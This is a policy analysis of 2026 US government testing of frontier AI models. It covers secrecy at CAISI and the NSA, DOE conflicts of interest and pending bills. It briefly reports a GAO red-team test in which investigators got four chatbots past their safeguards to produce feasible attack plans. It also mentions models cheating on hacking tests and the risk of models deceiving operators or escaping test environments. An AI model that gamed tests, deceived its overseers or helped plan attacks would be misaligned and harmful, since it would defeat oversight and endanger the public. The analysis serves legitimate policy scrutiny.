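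In June 2026, the secrecy extended to unclassified work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In his letter, he cited the DeepSeek evaluation and argued that such research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks. The public knows that CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from that summer, so the pause may have ended or had exceptions.

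### The case for and against secret results

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues against secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). She points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. When the government evaluates drugs or vehicles, by contrast, it publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. Under the order, an AI company will presumably learn its own model's score, but many of the people who defend critical infrastructure will not.

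Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CAISI published its findings on models that cheated in hacking tests, so other testers could look for the same loopholes in their own tests. If the NSA's classified benchmark has a loophole, only the few people with access to the benchmark can notice it.

Hickok acknowledges the best argument for secrecy, which is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy is even easier to justify for nuclear tests, where marking an answer as correct can reveal a secret. A published score could also help an attacker choose a chatbot, and attackers could follow a report on how testers got around a model's safeguards until the developer fixed the problem.

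These are good reasons to hide test questions, model answers and successful jailbreaks, but weaker reasons to hide how many people tested a model, for how long, and whether the developer had removed its safeguards. An outsider with those facts could tell a thorough test from a superficial one without learning anything useful for an attack.

Too much secrecy can also leave the government with fewer models to test. Semafor reported that when the White House kept its testing framework private in August and briefed only invited firms, people in the industry worried that other firms would know too little about it to volunteer. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Companies have less reason to volunteer if they cannot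 find out what they would be agreeing to or whether their competitors have agreed.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on November 18, 2026, disclosed much more about a test of GAO's own. That spring, investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get plans for terrorist attacks. They randomly assigned each chatbot to either a bombing scenario or an electrical grid attack scenario, and ran the experiment once per chatbot.

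All four chatbots produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, and each plan took less than 12 hours. The plans covered the target, timing and method. In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

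The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four said they had made improvements since the test. GAO tested each chatbot only once, so its results can't show how much those improvements have helped. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, nevertheless concluded that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous.

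Four successes in four attempts is a striking result, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of four successes in a row would be *p*⁴. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.47, so the results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47 to 100 percent. Even at the low end, common techniques would defeat the safeguards almost half the time.

The test is strong evidence that safeguards were weak in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of uplift, meaning how much the chatbots would add to a terrorist's abilities. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the chatbots contributed by combining it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks without AI. A feasible plan also does not show that someone could carry it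 out, since an attacker would still have to get the materials and avoid detection.

GAO also redacted specific results and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, but it shared its findings with the companies when they asked. As a result, the public knows how GAO ran the test and what it concluded, but someone planning an attack can't use the report to pick the most helpful chatbot.

NNSA could copy only part of this approach, because it would have to withhold a finding like GAO's main one, that the plans were feasible. It could still publish the number of testers, the hours they worked and the versions they tested. Auditors with security clearances could review the rest and report whether the work was sound, as GAO already does for other parts of the nuclear weapons program.

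### DOE as both tester and customer

Even a test with a published method can be biased if the tester needs the company's goodwill. On December 18, 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations interested in the Genesis Mission. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) includes chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All five developers also have testing agreements with CAISI.

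The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and the companies' descriptions suggest that they commit the parties to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with later agreements to govern specific projects. Anthropic says that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and with engineers who can build tools for them. Radical AI, a startup that runs a robotic laboratory, negotiated changes to the wording of its memorandum to suit its expertise, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

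In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced larger commitments to Genesis, with partners promising more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, access to AI models and direct funding. They made these commitments through a consortium of 41 outside organizations, all 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. The promised support is about 15 times the $52.4 million that DOE requested for 2027 for AI work, including the nuclear evaluations, in NNSA's nonproliferation account. DOE's announcement does not break the total down by company, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from developers whose models the government tests.

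A conflict of interest could affect a test without anyone falsifying a result. A laboratory that relies on a company's free computing credits might postpone an awkward test, understate a finding, or accept the public version of a model when it should have insisted on one without safeguards. The laboratory might also want a model to pass because its scientists already depend on that model. Anthropic's partnership announcement lists two past projects with DOE: the nuclear classifier it built with NNSA and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore.

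The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that launched Genesis, contains few protections against conflicts of interest in testing AI models. It requires the Secretary of Energy to write standard partnership agreements, set policies on intellectual property, impose cybersecurity rules on outside collaborators and vet the people who use the program's resources. These rules protect the government's data and the companies' inventions, but they do not prevent a team from testing a model that it also uses for research or one made by a company that supports its work. The order also requires an annual report on the partnerships, with the first due by November 24, 2026, but the report goes to the president and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

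More general federal procurement rules have long required FFRDCs to be objective and free from organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. But the laboratories' sponsor is DOE, which signed the partnership agreements and wants Genesis to succeed. A laboratory could disclose all its dealings with a company to DOE without anyone outside the department learning of them.

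DOE's structure offers some protection for the tests' independence, because the under secretary for science runs Genesis while NNSA leads the nuclear tests. NNSA's testers also come from the part of the agency that works to prevent nuclear terrorism, and they would face serious blame if they approved a model that later helped someone build a weapon. But the weapons laboratories also belong to the Genesis consortium.

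There are also good reasons to let the same organization use and test models. People who work with a model every day learn how to get its best answers, which a weapons expert using it for the first time may not know how to do. The Institute for Law & AI sees Genesis as a chance for the government to get better at understanding and governing AI-enabled science. DOE also works with several competing developers, so it could turn to another if one withdrew over a bad result. Regular users' experience is a strong reason to include them on a testing team, but the team's managers don't need to negotiate with the company or depend on its money.

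DOE could reduce the conflict inexpensively by publishing what each company contributes, assigning different managers to partnerships and tests, and having experts grade answers without knowing which company's model produced them. Blind grading would also protect a company that the government dislikes. This became a concern in April 2026, when the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Government testers may therefore face pressure to be too hard on a company as well as too easy on it.

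### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under Order 14409 the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, without outside experts who could catch errors.

This criticism overstates how concentrated the director's power is, because other agencies help develop the benchmark and the director has to consult officials before deciding on a model. The NSA also knows more about hacking than almost any other organization, and each additional reviewer could leak an unfixed software flaw. But everyone the director must consult works for the same president, and consulting them does not involve technical experts repeating the measurements.

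The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint qualified FFRDCs as outside assessors. Its examples are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would check the evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. FedRAMP approvals for cloud services already work similarly.

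The Federation argues that FFRDCs have no stake in the outcome because their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on funding from the AI companies. It accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the four centers already have Defense Department contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

An assessor can be independent of AI companies and still depend on the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds the four centers, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that a classified benchmark is badly designed. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and a review by the NSA's contractors would probably not persuade them.

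None of the four is a DOE laboratory, although nearly all of DOE's laboratories are also FFRDCs. The best reason to use DOE's laboratories is that they answer to a different department. Several also have cleared staff and classified computers. Those that study the power grid could check whether the NSA's benchmark covers attacks on industrial equipment as well as on ordinary computer networks.

The Genesis partnerships weaken the Federation's argument that FFRDCs have no stake in the results. A laboratory that receives computing credits or model access from OpenAI is less obviously neutral about OpenAI's next model than a center with no such partnership. The four centers would also need checking, since MIT and Carnegie Mellon may have their own ties to AI companies. DOE's laboratories also have too few people who understand both weapons and AI, and assigning them to cyber reviews would delay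 the nuclear tests that nobody else can do.

The most practical role for DOE's laboratories would be to review only the industrial part of the benchmark. Grid and cybersecurity specialists at Idaho or Pacific Northwest could do this before the NSA first uses the benchmark, and again after major changes. They would not have to examine every model, so the review would take none of the government's 30 days with a covered model. The other centers could check the rest of the benchmark and repeat a sample of the NSA's tests.

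The Federation's objection also applies to DOE, because NNSA's own experts grade the answers in its nuclear tests. Another weapons laboratory could check their grading, but an outside center without weapons designers could do little to check it. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear weapons, so if one tested a model, the other could grade a sample of the answers without seeing the first set of grades. Both laboratories answer to NNSA, so this review would be better at catching technical errors than at guarding against pressure from the agency's leaders.

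The order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organizations that get early access to covered models. The Federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. A water utility, for example, could then see whether it qualified and object if the government turned it down. Unlike the benchmark, these criteria would reveal little about how to attack a computer system, so the usual argument for secrecy hardly applies.

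## Proposals to write laboratory testing into law

No federal law requires AI companies to submit their models for testing, so the government's testers depend on the companies' consent. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several would make testing compulsory or write the testers' roles into law. The main bill that would put DOE in charge of compulsory tests dates from September 2025, and newer bills favor the Commerce Department.

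The table compares the leading proposals. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Who tests | Compulsory? | Part of DOE or its laboratories | Who can block a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | DOE | No | Assess AI risks and run research centers | Nobody | Expired in January 2025 |
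| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | DOE | Yes | Run the testing program | Nobody, if the developer takes part | No known action since September 2025 |
| Young-Cantwell bill (S. 3952) | NIST's center would write voluntary standards | No | No lead role | Nobody | Introduced |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Undecided | Undecided | Federal government, subject to a court challenge | Still in negotiation in October |
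| Cantwell framework | Government and outside groups | Yes | Possible source of weapons expertise | Undecided | Principles without bill text |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Yes | Help set hazard levels | Not specified | Policy outline |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | No lead role | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
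| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes | No lead role | Commerce regulator | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding safety standards | No lead role | Federal government | Revised version released |

### The Department of Energy AI Act

The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, was mainly a research bill. The original text would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, compared with the $1.97 billion DOE has requested for all its AI work in 2027. At least eight research centers at the national laboratories would each have received $30 million or more a year, and DOE would have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers. The bill specified no amount for testing models, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

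DOE would also have run a program to evaluate and reduce AI's safety and security risks. It would have had to list dangerous abilities, including producing classified information, helping with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against people's intentions. A month after the senators introduced the bill, DOE and Commerce signed the agreement that gave Commerce the lead on autonomy, so the two departments' work could have overlapped.

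DOE would have sought partnerships with companies, but the bill would not have required them to take part. A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on November 21, 2024, and the bill expired about six weeks later when that Congress ended. The Genesis Mission has since taken up much of the bill's research agenda, but not its risk program.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a DOE testing program.

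The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. At six operations per weight for every token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed that limit at about 1.7 trillion weights. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply, but that number is a crude measure of danger. A specialized biological model could be dangerous well below the limit, and general-purpose models below it will become more capable as training methods improve. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law.

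A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run. It would have to join the program and, on request, give DOE the model's code, training data, weights and software interface, along with details of how it built and trained the model. CAISI's voluntary agreements don't guarantee testers nearly this much access. DOE could use the weights to run the model on its own classified computers, and testers could use the training data to try to find out whether the model had copied a correct answer about weapons from a leaked document or pieced it together from public facts.

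DOE would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to set up the program, which would offer standardized and classified tests. The program's red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. "To the extent feasible," the program would also arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by independent testers. Blind evaluations could reduce the conflict of interest that arises when DOE tests models from companies that support its research.

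The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," which include an adversary turning a model into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and attempts by a model to deceive its operators. DOE's laboratories already work on the first two. But the definition also includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which a weapons laboratory has no obvious way to test. Loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could include one with an ordinary software bug.

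After the tests, DOE would give the developer a formal report that clearly identified the risks. This could conflict with the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, because DOE could not tell the developer's uncleared employees which of a model's answers were correct. DOE might have to give the developer something less specific, such as the list of warning signs that NNSA wrote for Anthropic.

A developer that didn't comply could not release or sell its model, or give outsiders access to it. The ban would also apply to open-weight models. The fine for breaking any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

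However, the bill would require developers only to take part in the testing program. A company that joined and handed over everything DOE requested could lawfully release a model that the testers considered dangerous. DOE could recommend precautions to the company or new powers to Congress, but the bill would not let it stop the release. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the reporting duty and the fine would still create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly develop into active regulation.

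The bill provides no new money, according to the same review. DOE would have to staff a national testing program from its existing budgets, although it already has too few people who understand both weapons and AI.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and then update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing rules, and ways to monitor the computers used for AI. DOE would also prepare options for controlling the development of superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." If DOE took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have only nine months of test results to use in the first plan. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

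In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the same bill, S. 2938. Solender (2026) reported the request in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* and linked to the bill's text. In their letter, the senators cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents hacked into public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

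Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill by mid-2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, has been negotiating a different AI bill. A large 2026 draft package from Sen. Blackburn's office, which includes rules on children's online safety, may offer another route. One part has the same headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for its sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation program.

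### Negotiations in the Senate

Cruz was working with Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would override state AI laws.

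The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz later said "independent judges" should have a role. Cruz also said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill keeps that focus, the law will be hard to carry out without DOE, whoever formally leads.

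On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost run out of time to act before the midterm elections. Thune was still working on a bill in October.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill by Republican Senator Todd Young that would write NIST's testing center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to reorganize or close the center, but developers could still refuse to take part.

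By October, Cantwell had moved toward compulsory testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a six-point plan under which NIST would set standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. Developers would also have to report safety incidents. Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the rules, though a committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal.

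The aide also suggested how to divide the tests. National security experts might be needed to test whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might be better suited to study whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce divides testing in a similar way, but under the aide's suggestion private groups would do some of Commerce's work.

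### The newest bills and Anthropic's draft

By early December, three House and Senate proposals had gone further toward giving the Commerce Department responsibility for overseeing AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these proposals, which are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

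The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, companies' duties would apply at once, even though DOE would have up to 90 days to set up the program for them to join.

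Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less strict and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to verify models instead of having the government test them directly.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill would instead require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The testing bills aim to find the danger before something goes wrong.

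Anthropic has also written a bill, which Politico published in October after the company circulated it privately in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a license and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the draft's threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and concludes that Commerce would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model.

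DOE would therefore have no power of its own to stop a model under Anthropic's draft. It is less clear whether its laboratories would do any of the testing. Commerce might still need them, because a court would want evidence that a model could cause a nuclear or biological catastrophe. In a nuclear case, much of that evidence could be Restricted Data, which the government could not present in open court.

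### A hazard scale modeled on nuclear safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy outline from November, proposes that NIST, DOE's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI models. Each level would have required safeguards, with stricter ones at higher levels. The outline does not identify a sponsor.

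The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The outline would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models and check whether the safeguards matched the risk. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

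The proposal is modeled on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. DOE assigns a nuclear facility to one of three categories according to how far the harm from an accident could spread: beyond the site, across the site, or only in the immediate area. It assesses the harm that could occur without safety systems to limit it. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model with its safeguards removed, then decide which safeguards it needs.

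Developers now choose their own danger thresholds, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "moderate." A common scale would make their ratings comparable. It would also let an NNSA tester tell a company that its model had reached a certain level without revealing which answers were correct. For nuclear weapons, this might be the most useful result that DOE could safely share, though even the level could reveal a little about what the model knew.

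The comparison with nuclear facilities is weaker for measurement. DOE can calculate how much radioactive material a building holds, but *CritBench* showed that a model's abilities depend partly on the tools people give it. The agencies would have to decide which tools to assume, and a model could move up a level when someone built a new tool, even though the model's weights had not changed.

Six months also looks short, because NIST is still working out how to measure uplift and laboratory trials are slow. The agencies could start with rough levels based on written tests and expert judgment, as long as they revised them as the evidence improved. Rough levels would be more useful for deciding which models need closer testing than which ones to ban.

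The outline would also apply stricter rules to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face civil liability if they hid them. DOE buys AI for nuclear weapons research, so similar rules could affect the laboratories as customers as well as testers.

### DOE, Commerce or private auditors?

The main argument for DOE is that only its laboratories have the expertise and secret data to check a model's nuclear answers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues more generally that governments' expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing frontier models. The company wants such tests to be mandatory before developers release the most advanced models.

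That argument is very strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for risks such as deception or unfair competition. Through the Genesis Mission, DOE also depends on some of the companies it would test. A law requiring every leading developer to hand over its weights would put copies of the world's most valuable models in one department, making DOE an even more attractive target for spies.

Commerce has more experience across different risks and already negotiates with companies for access. Companies would find one regulator easier to deal with than several. But Commerce's testing center is small and has had several changes of name and leadership since 2024. A law could make it more stable, though Congress would also have to fund it.

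Private auditors could grow faster than either department, since they can pay market salaries. They could also examine both how a company works and what its models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

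An auditor that a company chooses and pays may hesitate to fail its customer. Private auditors also lack the clearances and weapons knowledge to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. The profession is new, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. American companies may have to gain experience with audits quickly, since the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

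Congress could combine these approaches. Microsoft proposes that companies test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and the government tests for the most serious risks. A Commerce regulator could have the legal power to block a model but rely on DOE for nuclear tests and for classified biological and chemical tests. The law would then need to require DOE to run the tests Commerce requests and to fund the work. The 2024 agreement does neither, and neither would a bill that only named Commerce as the regulator.

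### The case against compulsion

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have warned against heavy regulation. In September 2026, Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation." In a social media post that Solender cites, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy," dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

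Some of the companies that would have to comply disagree, including Microsoft and OpenAI. In June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework. Large companies may have their own reasons to support regulation, since they can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller competitor. A rule that covers only the most advanced models would reduce this problem, but a new company would still face the full cost as soon as it built one.

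The argument about China applies more strongly to some bills than to others. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a shortage of testers could delay American models while foreign ones went on sale. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company that had cooperated could probably release its model before DOE finished the tests. Testing models during training would also cause less delay than testing them once they were ready for sale.

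A more serious objection is that the law might not reach the models that worry people most. DOE can download and test an open-weight model from a Chinese company without permission, but a fine would have little effect on a developer with no business in the United States, and blocking the model would not remove the copies people already have. Compulsory testing would still cover the American companies that have the strongest models, and DOE could use what it learned from those tests to warn the public about foreign models with similar abilities.

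Mandatory testing could also make companies less cooperative. A company that volunteers for a test can show government experts how to get the best results from its model, while one that fears a ban may hand over only what the law requires. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly addresses this by requiring detailed technical information, but it can't force a company's engineers to be helpful. Companies may be more willing to be frank because the bill includes no power to block models.

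Finally, critics could argue that an administration could use compulsory testing against companies it dislikes. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. But the government can already pressure companies in other ways. In June, it used export controls to take Anthropic's models out of public use. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. A law could at least make the grounds for blocking a model public and, as the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft proposes, let the company challenge the decision in court.
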